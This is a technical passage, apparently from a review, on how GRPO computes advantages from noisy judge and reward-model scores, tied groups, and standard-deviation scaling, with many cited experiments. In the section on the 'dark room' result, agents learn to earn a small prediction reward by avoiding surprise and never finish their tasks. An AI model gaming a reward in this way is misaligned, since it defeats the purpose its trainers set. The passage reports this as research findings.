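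Larger groups do not make the sign of each answer's advantage more reliable, because each answer's score keeps its own judging error. Averaging m independent judgments of each answer divides the error variance by m, which multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by m. For an answer one standard deviation from the mean in a group of eight, using four judgments instead of one raises the SNR from 0.25 to 1 and the chance of a correct sign from 0.70 to 0.86. Sixteen judgments raise that chance to 0.98.

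More reliable signs may still not be worth the cost, because independent errors on different answers partly cancel in a centred update. The money could instead buy more answers, each judged once. Suppose generating an answer costs a and judging it once costs j. If differences between prompts are small, the error in the update is roughly proportional to

(variance of true quality + σ²/m) / (number of answers)

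For a fixed budget, this is smallest when

m = √((a/j) / SNR)

At an SNR of 0.25, if a judgment takes as much compute as an answer, two judgments per answer are best, and four are no better than one. If an answer takes four times as much compute as a judgment, as it might when the policy writes long chains of reasoning, four judgments per answer are best and cut the squared error by 36% compared with one. At an SNR of 1, if a judgment and an answer take the same compute, one judgment per answer is best.

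Some training runs already repeat the judgment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), two players argue over a solution and a judge model picks the winner eight times. A player who wins six of the eight votes gets a reward of 0.75. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 Mini judged ten times whether it or another model had written an answer, and the share of its votes that named itself was the reward estimate. A single yes-or-no vote has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Averaging independent votes lowers that maximum to 0.18 for eight votes and 0.16 for ten.

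One call to the judge is sometimes enough, because a judge that replies with a single digit assigns a probability to every digit, and some providers disclose these probabilities. If a judge gives 60% to a 3 and 40% to a 4, its expected rating is 3.4, which is the average that repeated calls at temperature 1 would approach. This works less well for a judge that reasons before it scores, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it wrote in that call.

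### Errors that survive repetition

Averaging repeated calls reduces only the part of the error that changes from call to call. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the scores of good and middling plans for eight travellers had a variance of 0.42 across exact repeats and 1.10 across rewordings. If call-to-call variation and the effect of wording simply add up, wording accounts for 0.68 of the 1.10. Averaging four calls then lowers the total to 0.79, a fall of 29%, compared with 75% if the errors were fully independent. More calls cannot bring it below 0.68. Repetition would not help with Gemini, which gave identical inputs identical scores, or with a lasting preference for long answers or tables.

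Using several different judges helps only where their errors differ. *OSReward* (2026), which tests models as judges of computer-use agents, found that rerunning a judge on the same input at a temperature of 0.7 changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. The best judges tended to misjudge the same difficult cases, and a majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge but cost several times as much.

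Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of judges during training in *Judging the Judges*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions using GRPO with groups of eight answers, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against lists of criteria. The model scored 0.296 when trained with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge and 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1. Averaging the two judges' ratings gave 0.307, worse than using DeepSeek alone. An average still contains systematic errors from both judges, so adding a worse judge can outweigh the benefit of having a second, independent rating.

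Liu and colleagues then gave an advantage of zero to any answer on which the two judges differed by more than 30% of the scale. This removed about 5% of the answers and raised the score to 0.347. Their best configuration, which also gave more weight to a judge whose probabilities were concentrated on one rating, scored 0.364. On science questions the gain over the best single judge was small, from 0.406 to 0.412.

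Dropping answers that judges disagree on makes sense if the disagreement comes from error. On questions of taste, two judges may disagree because they share the preferences of different groups of readers. If those answers are dropped, the policy learns only from answers on which the groups agree.

### Borrowing information from other prompts

A small group gives a rough estimate of the policy's expected reward on a prompt. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, improve it by pulling the group's mean towards the mean of the other prompts in the batch. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it goes back to work by Charles Stein and Willard James, who showed that when someone estimates several means at once, pulling them towards a common value can reduce the total error. The baseline for answer i is

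bᵢ = (1 − λ) × (mean reward of the other answers to the prompt) + λ × (mean reward on the other prompts)

The weight λ is close to v/(v + s), where v is the average variance of the rewards within a prompt divided by G − 1, and s is the variance of the expected reward across prompts. Suppose right-or-wrong rewards have an average variance of 0.15 within prompts, and success rates have a variance of 0.08 across prompts. With four answers per prompt (G = 4), v is 0.05 and λ is about 0.38. With sixteen (G = 16), v is 0.01 and λ is about 0.11, because the group's own mean is more reliable. Random judging error raises v, so noisier scores lead to more pooling.

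Neither mean includes the reward of answer i, and λ is computed from the other prompts, so the expected gradient stays correct. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) derives a similar baseline from a Bayesian model and proves that, under the model's assumptions, this baseline has a lower expected error than the leave-one-out mean for any finite number of samples.

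Zeng and colleagues compared shrinkage with five other baselines by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, with 64 questions per step and five runs for each setting:

| Answers per question | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best other baseline | 54.8% | 56.5% | 58.3% |
| Shrinkage | 55.2% | 57.3% | 58.9% |

Another experiment used a learned reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions. Compared with the leave-one-out baseline, shrinkage raised the win rate from 20.2% to 23.4% on a creative-writing benchmark and from 55.3% to 56.7% on the first version of Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

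In four training runs, shrinkage lowered the variance of the gradient by 11% to 67%. The largest figure is surprising because even a perfect baseline removes only the c₃ part of the error. If c₂ and c₃ are equal, as Gong and colleagues roughly found, that part is at most 1/G of the total, which is half for groups of two and a quarter for groups of four. Some of the larger reductions may come from comparing policies that had already diverged during training, since gradients vary less once a policy's answers become more uniform.

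### Groups of two

In a group of two, the mean lies halfway between the rewards and the standard deviation is half their difference. Unless the rewards are equal, standardization therefore gives the higher-scoring answer +1 and the other −1, however large the gap, so scores of 9 and 2 produce the same advantages as 7.1 and 7.0.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that two answers are enough. They say GRPO works by contrasting better answers with worse ones, much like Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and that a larger group only estimates the same contrast more precisely. In their experiments, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the answers and 21% of the training time. An earlier version of the paper described the two group sizes as on par.

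The argument is strongest for exact right-or-wrong rewards. Two such rewards differ by 1 or not at all, so standardization doubles the centred advantages without changing the relative weight of different prompts. The remaining drawback is a noisier gradient. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports rapid fluctuations in the training objective on GSM8K with groups of two, which eased with groups of four and eight. The small loss that Wu and colleagues found suggests that this noise need not reduce final performance much. Zeng and colleagues found a larger loss, about 3.5 points, when going from eight answers to two, but their runs with two answers also used only a quarter as many answers in total.

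The case for sampling pairs is weaker when a noisy judge uses a graded scale. If true quality and judging errors are both normally distributed and the SNR is 0.25, the judge orders a random pair correctly only 65% of the time. Judging each answer four times raises this to 75%. Misordered pairs tend to have close scores, so centring alone gives them small advantages, but standardization gives them the same ±1 as a pair with a clear winner. Discarding the size of the difference also matters if the policy is supposed to reflect how opinion divides, which a later section covers.

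## Handling groups in which every answer gets the same score

Another drawback of groups of two is that both answers often get the same score. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, both answers are right or both are wrong in 82% of groups, and the rewards from those groups contribute nothing to the update. Larger groups tie less often, but in some published training runs more than half of all groups still tied.

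### How often groups tie

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p and the verifier makes no mistakes. The answers are independent draws, so all G are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a tied group is therefore

P(tie) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.008 | under 0.001 |
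| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Putting a training set's average success rate into this formula underestimates the tie rate when prompts differ in difficulty. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such differences can only raise the tie rate. For example, if half the prompts have a success rate of 0.95 and half 0.05, the average is 0.5, but 66% of groups of eight tie. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with groups of four. The model's average success rate of about 0.25 predicts ties in 32% of groups, but 69% of the 800 groups logged in one run tied. The answers were all wrong in 55% of the 800 groups and all right in 14.5%.

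Other runs on mathematics show similar rates. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged 16,882 training steps on MATH with groups of eight and found ties in 58.8% of them. The rate rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, perhaps because an improving policy solves more prompts on all eight attempts. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, report tie rates of 28% to 45% for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Across 245 training configurations, the tie rate early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The configurations also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both ties and accuracy, so the correlation does not show how much removing ties would improve accuracy.

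A tied group can still move the model, because GRPO's drift penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference copy. Yu and colleagues point out that only this penalty guides the update from such a group. If most groups tie, the penalty acts on every group but the rewards act on only a minority, so a penalty that suits a run with few ties may hold the policy back in a run with many. Tied groups had no effect in the work of He and colleagues, who set the penalty to zero.

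Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one, produce fewer complete ties because the criteria add up to many possible totals. Many individual criteria still have no effect, because centring removes the contribution of any criterion that all or none of the answers meet, whatever its weight. *RuACT* (2026) examined 122,768 cases of one criterion applied to one group while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions. In 25% of cases no answer met the criterion, and in 36% every answer did.

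*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that, within groups scored by rubric, about 6% of answer pairs had equal totals in one of its two subject areas and about 21% in the other. Complete ties were more common when a judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately to answer prompts and to write the rubrics for them. On 100 fixed prompts, 27% to 32% of groups were tied up to step 800, and 44% were tied at step 1,000. By then the rubrics had also deteriorated, with the share in a valid format falling from 99% at step 600 to 82%.

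Scores can also cluster at either end of a scale. While building *QUEST* (2026), a system that writes research reports, the developers tried two scoring methods, and neither separated good reports from poor ones. A judge first marked each criterion as unmet, partly met or met, and about half of the scores were close to the maximum. The judge then compared each report with one by a stronger model and marked nearly every report as a loss.

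### What happens when only mixed groups count

A mixed group contains at least one right and one wrong answer. On a hard prompt, a group is mixed only if it includes a rare success, so mixed groups have a higher average than the policy's true success rate. Their expected mean is

E[mean | mixed] = (p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, this is 0.1 / 0.57, or about 0.176. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that centred advantages within mixed groups are on average too low if p is below one half, too high if p is above it, and correct if p is exactly one half. In the example, the average error is 0.1 − 0.176 = −0.076.

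A right answer should get an advantage of 1 − p = 0.90. Subtracting the average mean of 0.176 suggests that it gets 0.82, but the correct figure is 0.79, because groups that contain a given right answer have a still higher mean. The exact formula is

E[advantage | right answer, mixed] = (G − 1)(1 − p) / (G(1 − p^(G−1)))

Nearly all of the drop from 0.90 to 0.79 comes from centring's harmless factor of (G − 1)/G. Selecting mixed groups mainly affects the wrong answers, which should each get −0.10 but get −0.168 on average in a mixed group. The 48% of wrong answers that fall in tied groups get zero, which brings the average over all groups to −0.0875, again seven-eighths of the correct value. A centred update therefore has no bias in direction if tied groups stay in the average as zeros. Yang, Chen and colleagues state that their theorem applies only to mixed groups.

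Discarding tied groups can introduce a bias, depending on how the run replaces them. If the run draws new prompts at random, a prompt with p = 0.1 enters the batch less often, but its average update is larger when it does, which exactly offsets the difference. If the run instead resamples the same prompt until its answers get different scores, a prompt with p = 0.1 gets 1.76 times the weight it should, while one with p = 0.5 gets almost exactly the right weight.

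Yang, Chen and colleagues propose a correction called HA-DW, which keeps a running estimate of the policy's accuracy over recent batches. If a group's mean is d below this estimate, the method multiplies the advantages of right answers by e^d and those of wrong answers by e^(−d). If the mean is d above it, the method swaps the two factors. It then multiplies every advantage by a constant, for which 1.3 worked best. With a running accuracy of 0.5 and one right answer out of eight, d is 0.375, so the factors are 1.45 for the right answer and 0.69 for the wrong ones.

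On five mathematics benchmarks, HA-DW raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 46.5 to 48.7, while doubling the group size to 16 raised it only to 47.0. Removing bias probably does not explain the gain. In the example, the factor alone turns a centred advantage of 0.875 into 1.27, although no true advantage can exceed 1. With the constant set to 1, the score was 47.4, so more than half of the gain depended on a multiplier that applies equally to all answers. Giving more weight to rare successes is also risky when the verifier makes mistakes. When the researchers flipped the verdicts on some hard prompts during training, HA-DW's lead over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

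### Discarding tied groups and predicting which prompts will split

The simplest remedy is dynamic sampling, DAPO's practice of replacing tied groups. If a share t of groups tie, the run has to generate 1/(1 − t) groups for each one it keeps, which is 2.4 at the tie rate in the MATH run and 3.3 at the rate in the GSM8K run. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that resamples the same prompt up to a limit. On mathematics problems, this version raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 37.7% to 38.5%, but more than half of the groups it generated still tied.

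Discarding groups with tied scores works less well when the verifier is unreliable. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, a group of eight wrong answers gets mixed scores 34% of the time and passes the filter. On very hard prompts, most of the groups that pass may have mixed scores only because of verifier errors.

A run can avoid some of this sampling by skipping prompts that are likely to tie. The policy's current success rate is a weak guide, because two prompts with the same rate today may develop differently as training proceeds. Ellison and colleagues forecast the change with a short trial run, in these steps:

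1. Train the model on 512 prompts for six passes, using the same settings as in the main run.
2. Sample four answers to every prompt from the original model and four from the trial model.
3. Estimate both success rates as (number right + ½) / 5, so that four failures do not count as proof that the prompt is impossible.
4. Multiply the chance that a group splits at the later success rate by the fall in the chance that all its answers are wrong.
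5. Sample prompts with higher scores more often, while keeping some probability for every prompt.

For groups of eight, a prompt whose success rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.41, while one that rises from 0.55 to 0.92 scores only 0.001 because the policy will soon solve it nearly every time. With this method, the smaller model reached 39.5%, and the share of groups whose answers got different scores rose from 45.8% to 60.7%. The trial used 14.7% as many samples as the main run. The main run matched the best accuracy of ordinary GRPO after 68.5% of training, so the total saving, including the trial, was about 17%. Adding dynamic sampling raised accuracy to 40.1%.

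Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, selected only two prompts for training, one that the model solved about one time in eight and one that it failed about one time in eight, so that GRPO would give the rare outcome in each group a large advantage. The trained model solved 22.2% of AIME 2025 questions within eight attempts, compared with 16.8% after training on two prompts chosen for the variance of their results. However, the hard prompt came from AIME 2025, where a single question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Even with ideal selection, when the success rate is one in eight, every answer gets the same score in about a third of groups.

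### Rewarding or penalising a whole group

If a fixed baseline replaces the group's mean, every right answer can get an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. Training on an all-wrong group then makes all of its answers less likely. Nie and colleagues prove that, on average, some of the lost probability goes to right answers, provided the policy can already produce them. They found no improvement in a 2-billion-parameter model that could rarely produce right answers.

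Subtracting a fixed baseline instead of the group mean adds no information on average, because both give the right expected update direction for each prompt. The fixed baseline also usually makes individual updates noisier. When the policy always solves a prompt, the fixed baseline only makes the sampled solutions more likely than equally good ones that the policy happened not to sample.

The reported gains are still very large. With groups of four on GSM8K, Nie and colleagues measured 73.8% accuracy for the fixed baseline and 28.4% for standardized advantages, averaged over seven runs. The untrained model scored 25.5%. But it scored 81.4% in another of their tests on GSM8K questions, which allowed answers of up to 512 tokens, whereas training had cut answers off at 256. The low starting score therefore probably reflects a length limit or an answer format more than weak arithmetic. With the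 512-token limit, the fixed baseline scored 93.2% and standardized advantages scored 85.3%.

Larger groups removed most of the difference. With groups of eight, standardized advantages reached 81.7% on GSM8K, compared with 85.8% for the fixed baseline. On a sample of 500 MATH problems, the fixed baseline averaged 29.3% and standardized advantages 32.3%. The fixed baseline's three runs scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, so its result depended heavily on chance.

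He et al. get a similar effect by adding artificial rewards to a tied group before computing the mean and standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers are right and the algorithm adds one artificial reward of 0.5. Each real answer then gets an advantage of +0.35. Standardization makes this figure the same for any artificial reward below 1. The method needs no extra answers, and the researchers report gains of four to six percentage points on mathematics. Like a fixed baseline, it gives every answer in a tied group the same advantage.

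Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested the same idea alongside several others. They trained two Qwen3 models on about 4,300 MATH problems that each model had solved eight times out of eight before training. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following:

| Change to the training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
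|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Three artificial rewards of zero | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Right solutions with the final answer altered | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Solutions written to be wrong | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Added reward-model score | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Added judge's score for reasoning | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| Added judge's score for variety | 28.0 | 35.1 |

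Artificial zeros helped the smaller model but hurt the larger one. Yang, Wang and colleagues also tried one, two and eight zeros with the larger model, and every version did worse than ordinary GRPO. They used only easy problems, whereas many of the ties in the experiments by He and colleagues came from problems the model always failed. This difference may explain the conflicting results. Penalising failed answers at least makes the policy more likely to produce different ones, while rewarding every success only reinforces what it already does.

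### Adding answers that the policy did not give

The best result in the table came from adding real failures to groups with no wrong answers. The researchers told the current policy to write incorrect solutions and put two of them in each group of eight. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution also created a difference in reward, but it lowered both scores, probably because the update then penalised sound reasoning. The failures have to be ones the policy could plausibly make. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gain was only 0.7 points.

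When every sampled answer in a group is wrong, a reference answer can be added to the group. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *EmoGavel* on a subjective task, in which a model watched a video clip and chose which of two descriptions of a person's emotions human raters had preferred. When all four sampled choices were wrong, the researchers added the human choice with an advantage of +u and gave each sampled choice −u, where u is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the human choice. If that probability was 0.2, the human choice got an advantage of +0.8 and each sampled choice got −0.8.

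Adding this step to the otherwise complete method raised the score on natural pairs from 78.9 to 79.8. The score rose more, from 85.6 to 88.2, on pairs in which one description was clearly wrong because it contained a deliberate error. When people disagree about a pair, the recorded choice may reflect the taste of a few raters, and u is largest where the model is most confident that they chose wrongly. Anyone using this remedy on opinions should therefore restrict it to pairs on which the raters largely agreed.

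Both methods are harder to use for open-ended writing. A single reference letter of condolence would teach the policy to imitate one writer's style, even though many other letters would be as good. A deliberately tactless letter would give a clear contrast, but the policy would learn to avoid a fault it may never have had.

### Finer scores and extra reward terms

A finer score can break ties without adding answers to the group. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes that rewards vary whenever answers differ in quality and keep partial credit instead of reducing it to pass or fail. The reward in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* draws on a statistical model from educational testing. With this reward, differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for a share of total reward variance that was 1.2 to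 2.2 times the share with ordinary rubric points.

*ARBOR* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching, and adds rubric scores for the search process to the reward for the final answer. The rubric scores created differences in 32% to 42% of the groups that had tied on the final answer. The effect was largest in groups where every answer had failed, where the number of ties fell by 54% to 61%. This makes sense because one failed search may have come much closer than another.

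Breaking ties with an extra score does not guarantee better training. In experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues, adding a reward model's score helped both of the models being trained, a judge's score for reasoning helped one, and a judge's score for variety made both worse. When every answer passes the verifier, the extra score alone determines the update. Giving it a small weight does little to limit its effect, because standardization scales even tiny differences up to full size. The extra score therefore has to be reliable enough to serve as the only reward.

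### What a tie means on a subjective task

Eight condolence letters that all get 4 out of 5 may be equally good, or the scale may be too coarse to separate them. If all eight get a 5, the scores may have hit the top of the scale. Making the scores differ helps when the scale is too coarse or its top is too low, because it restores information that the scores left out. If the letters are equally good, any difference comes from noise or an incidental preference of the judge, and the policy will learn it.

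The average score gives a first indication of why the answers tied. Ties at the top of the scale suggest a ceiling, while ties in the middle suggest either a coarse scale or equal quality. This check needs absolute scores because, as *Focal Reward* (2026) shows, comparisons between answers alone are not enough to tell whether they all meet a criterion or all miss it.

It also helps to check whether the answers differ at all. Chen and colleagues automate this check for groups with nearly equal scores. They count how many three-word sequences recur across the answers and use a separate model to measure how similar the answers are in meaning. If the answers are close on both measures, the researchers leave the group out of the update. If the answers differ, the researchers attribute the similar scores to the rubric and store the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as training material for writing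 better rubrics. In their tests, this method did better on all eight tasks than switching between the two kinds of training on a fixed schedule.

In matters of taste, two letters can differ in every sentence and still be equally good, so a tied score may be accurate. To check, people from the chosen pool of readers should compare pairs of tied answers from a sample of these groups. They should see each pair in random order and be allowed to state no preference. If ten readers all choose a side, nine or more will agree by chance only about 2% of the time, so that much agreement suggests a real difference that the scale missed. If most readers have no preference, the tie is accurate. If five strongly prefer one letter and five the other, the average is tied because the readers disagree, and a finer average score would not remove that disagreement.

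To confirm a ceiling, the team can add a letter that the readers clearly prefer to the tied ones. If the judge also gives it the top mark, the scale needs more demanding criteria. If the tied letters got a 4 and the better one also gets a 4, the scale needs finer steps. The team can then rescore the tied groups on the new scale and check that the differences in score match the readers' choices.

Several remedies that work in mathematics are unsuitable for subjective rewards. A fixed baseline needs a score that separates good answers from bad ones on every prompt, but the overall level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. If the baseline is 3 and the judge gives nearly every letter a 4, training would reinforce nearly everything the policy writes. Discarding tied groups is safer, but it removes the prompts on which the judge cannot tell answers apart, so a judge with a coarse scale can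 shift training away from whole subjects. Logging the tie rate by subject would reveal this shift. Where readers find the answers equally good, the advantages can stay at zero and the prompt can be sampled less often.

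## Deciding whether to divide by the group's standard deviation

A judge rarely gives eight equally good answers the same score. A slightly noisy judge might score them 7, 7, 8, 7, 6, 7, 7 and 7. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives the 8 an advantage of +2, the 6 an advantage of −2, and the others zero. Suppose the answers to another prompt score 3, 3, 3, 3, 9, 9, 9 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 3, so the good answers get +1 and the poor ones −1. An answer that gained one point by chance gets twice the advantage of an answer that beat the poor ones by six points. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the nonzero advantages would be ±1 in the first group and ±3 in the second. Researchers who train image generators call an advantage like the 8's an "illusory advantage", and a later section covers their remedy.

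### How much of an update is error

Suppose that the answers to each prompt are equally good, and that the judge adds a point by mistake 10% of the time. A group of eight has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of containing no mistakes. In practically all of the other 57% of groups, the scores differ, and the judge's mistakes alone produce a full-size update. These groups most often contain one mistake, which gives the answer with the extra point an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38.

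Random mistakes of this kind only make training noisier. But if the mistakes favour a feature such as a confident tone, the updates add up, and the policy learns that feature even from prompts where all the answers are equally good.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyse the problem by treating each score as true quality plus error, as in the noise estimates earlier. Division scales the total variance of a group's scores to 1, so the share that comes from the error variance σ² is

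σ² / (variance of true quality + σ²) = 1 / (1 + SNR)

Error accounts for 20% of the variance of the advantages at a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, 50% at a ratio of 1, 80% at 0.25, and 100% when the answers are equally good.

Dropping the division changes how much each group counts, but not error's share of the variance within a group, because division scales quality and error by the same factor. Suppose the error variance is 1 on every prompt, and the variance of true quality is 9 on half of the prompts and 0.25 on the rest. Error then makes up 10% of the variance in the first kind of group and 80% in the second. With division, all groups count equally, so the error share across the batch is 45%. With centring alone, the two kinds of group contribute variances of 10 and 1.25, so error makes up 2 of the total 11.25, or 18%.

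This benefit depends on the judge being about equally reliable on every prompt. If its scores are erratic on some prompts, the errors widen the spread of scores there, and centring alone gives those prompts the most weight. Dividing by the standard deviation would at least give them the same weight as the rest.

### Reward-model scores and exact rewards

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested both versions while developing DARLING, a method that rewards answers for being both good and different from one another. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight answers per prompt and a learned reward model for quality. One reward used quality alone. Another multiplied quality by the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. DARLING itself multiplied quality by the share of the other answers that differed in meaning. The table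 gives each result with division and then without it:

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard creative-writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Eight of the nine figures rose without division. The creative-writing win rates have margins of error of three or four points, so the differences there are less certain than the consistent gains on AlpacaEval. Division was not the main reason that ordinary GRPO made the model repetitive. The starting model gave 5.28 distinct answers on the same test, and training reduced that by 3.2. Dropping division while rewarding quality alone recovered only 0.2 of the loss.

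The researchers found that division neither helped nor hurt on competition mathematics, where the rewards were exact 1s and 0s. They attribute the difference from the reward-model result to noise in the reward model. This explanation fits the formula, but the models and tasks also differed, and the researchers did not measure the reward model's error. The comparison is therefore good evidence for dropping the division when rewards come from a reward model, but weaker evidence that noise is the reason.

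### Filtering out prompts with little spread

Another way to limit the effect of small differences is to drop groups whose rewards vary little before computing the update. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) propose this in *RAGEN-2* for agents that act over several turns. They sorted training prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance. The gradient from rewards grew steadily from the lowest-variance bucket to the highest, while the gradient from the drift penalty and a bonus for varied output was the same size in every bucket.

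For centred rewards, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality explains the first pattern. A group's update is the average of each answer's advantage times the push towards it, so

size of update ≤ (standard deviation of the rewards) × (root-mean-square size of the pushes)

As the rewards in a group converge, their standard deviation shrinks to zero, and so does the limit on how much they can contribute to the update. The penalty and bonus then dominate. Division replaces the standard deviation in that limit with 1, so the limit no longer shrinks, and the update can stay large even if the remaining differences are all error.

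Wang, Gui and colleagues focus mainly on what they call template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning looks varied but would suit any prompt equally well. The penalty and the bonus do not depend on the prompt, so updates dominated by them can erase the connection between the prompt and the reasoning. They measured this connection by comparing the probability the model assigned to a piece of reasoning under its own prompt with the probability it assigned under other prompts. One such measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while entropy, the usual measure of variety, had a slightly negative correlation.

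Their filter ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps those with the highest variance until they account for a set share of the batch's total variance. If four prompts have variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 and the share is 75%, the filter keeps the first two. They report better performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution.

The filter works on noisy scores as long as errors are small compared with the real differences on the best prompts. In the example with occasional mistakes, a group with one mistake has a variance of 0.11, while the group of 3s and 9s has a variance of 9. But reward variance includes the judge's error, so the filter also selects prompts on which the judge's scores are erratic. Like discarding tied groups, it can move training away from subjects on which the judge uses only a narrow part of the scale.

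### A small extra reward that drove success to zero

Wang (2026) reports the most severe failure on record in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text. An agent has up to 50 steps and gets a reward of 10 for completing the task and 0 for failing. Rewards this rare make learning slow, so Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. At each step, the agent received 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. Over a whole attempt, these changes add up to the last accuracy minus the first, so the extra reward totals at most 0.1.

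When all the attempts in a group fail, nearly all the differences in reward come from the extra term, even though it is small beside a reward of 10. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor in the rewards, so lowering the extra term's weight of 0.1 has almost no effect in these groups. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and success ended at 0% or 1% each time. The agents had learned to stay in situations where nothing surprising happened, so they predicted their next observation perfectly but used all 50 steps and never completed a task.

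Wang also varied the other ingredients, using a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Rewards | Scaling | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Division | 49.5% |
| Task success | Centring alone | 52.6% |
| Task success and prediction | Division | 1.0% |
| Task success and prediction | Centring alone | 51.6% |
| Task success and prediction | Division, leaving out groups that all failed | 39.6% |
| Task success and random numbers | Division | 23.4% |

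The random numbers had the same variance as the prediction reward, but the policy could not learn to raise them. They cut success by about half, which estimates the damage from amplified noise alone. The prediction reward did more damage because the policy could learn to earn it without completing the task. With centring alone, the prediction reward neither helped nor hurt.

Each rate averages six checks of 32 games, and several come from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little. The collapse is well established, since it happened in all eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the ordinary division, across three model sizes. The effect may be weaker in other settings, because Wang's software standardized every step of four attempts together. With up to 200 values in the pool, single advantages reached 5 to 9, whereas standardizing four whole-answer rewards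 cannot produce an advantage above 1.73.

### One extreme score hides the other differences

Division can also make real differences too small. Suppose a reward model scores eight answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The answer with a 7 gets an advantage of +1.60 and the one with a 1 gets −1.60, a gap of 3.2. Then suppose a fault changes one of the 4s to 100. The mean rises to 16 and the standard deviation to 31.8. The faulty answer gets +2.64, the 7 gets −0.28 and the 1 gets −0.47. The gap between the best and worst of the correctly scored answers shrinks to 0.19, and the update makes all seven less likely.

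*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds in general. As one score grows without limit, its advantage approaches √(G − 1), every other advantage approaches −1/√(G − 1), and the differences among the others vanish. Centring alone would keep the gap of 6 between the best and worst answers, but the faulty answer would get an advantage of +84 and could dominate the batch. The paper also shows that a better estimate of the group's centre does not solve the problem, because as long as every answer's distance from the centre is divided by the same number, either the extreme advantage grows without limit or the differences among the other answers disappear.

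They therefore limit each distance before scaling it. If u is the distance from a robust centre, they replace it with

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

This leaves small distances almost unchanged and keeps large ones from exceeding κ. They then divide by the root mean square of the limited distances. In the example, with the median of 4.5 as the centre and κ set to 3, the faulty answer gets +1.67, the answer scored 7 gets +1.07 and the one scored 1 gets −1.27. The gap between the best and worst answers is 2.35. Instead of the median, the researchers use a centre that combines robust averages from several blocks of scores.

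They tested the method on 5,000 saved groups of 16 reward-model scores. In each group, they shifted one score by 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved scores. Ordinary standardization kept 3.6% of the contrast among the other answers, while the robust method kept 52%. Using a robust centre without the limit kept only 3.5%. These shifts were extreme, at about 110 times the typical spread within a group.

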